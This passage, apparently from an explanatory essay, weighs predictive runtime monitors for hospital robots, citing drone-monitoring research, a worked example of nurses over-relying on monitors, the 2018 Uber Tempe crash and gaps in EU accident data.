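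There is technical evidence that monitors can give useful warnings. Sankaranarayanan's *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems* describes monitors that estimate the chance that an aircraft or robot will enter an unsafe area. One extrapolates from past movement and predicted 4 and 6 seconds ahead on 45 minutes of drone flights over Colorado. Another infers the vehicle's goal, such as reaching a place while avoiding a mountain, and predicts further ahead and more accurately. This second monitor relies on a simplified model of the robot's motion and can represent only a limited range of goals. Patients who change their minds about where they are going would be harder to predict than drones.

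Sceptics reply that forecasting adds unverified components and that people will rely on the forecasts too much. Suppose a nurse walking with patients notices 90% of those who are about to faint, and the hospital adds a monitor that detects 80%. The nurse now looks up less often and notices only half of the cases that the monitor misses, so together they detect 80% + 10% = 90%, the same as before. If the nurse notices only 30% of the missed cases, the total falls to 86% and patients are less safe than they were without the monitor. These figures are invented, but the experiments described earlier found that people tended to follow a robot's confidence reports whether or not the reports were accurate.

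A fatal crash supports the case for both forecasting and a simple, independent braking function. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. A correct prediction would have left ample time to slow down. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the test software was in control, so no simple, independent function could brake the car. The safety driver, who should have compensated, was looking away from the road.

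This favours using forecasts early on the ward and keeping the protective stop independent of them. The forecasts can then prevent some faints and needless stops, and a wrong forecast can't disable the protective stop. The risk of over-reliance remains, and the hospital can reduce it only by keeping nurses on escorts until a trial shows that patients are as safe without a nurse.

Accident statistics don't yet show which side is right. The European Commission has ordered a study of accidents with high-risk machinery, and the draft minutes list inconsistent national data, limited detail and differing reporting methods among its problems. The data concentrate on accidents at work because the European Injury Database, which covers other injuries, had an incompatible structure. A patient injured by a hospital robot might therefore not appear at all. Participants also asked for an investigation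 of whether the machine was at fault in each accident. For a robot with a forecasting monitor, that would require records of when each warning was given, how staff responded and whether the protective stop worked.
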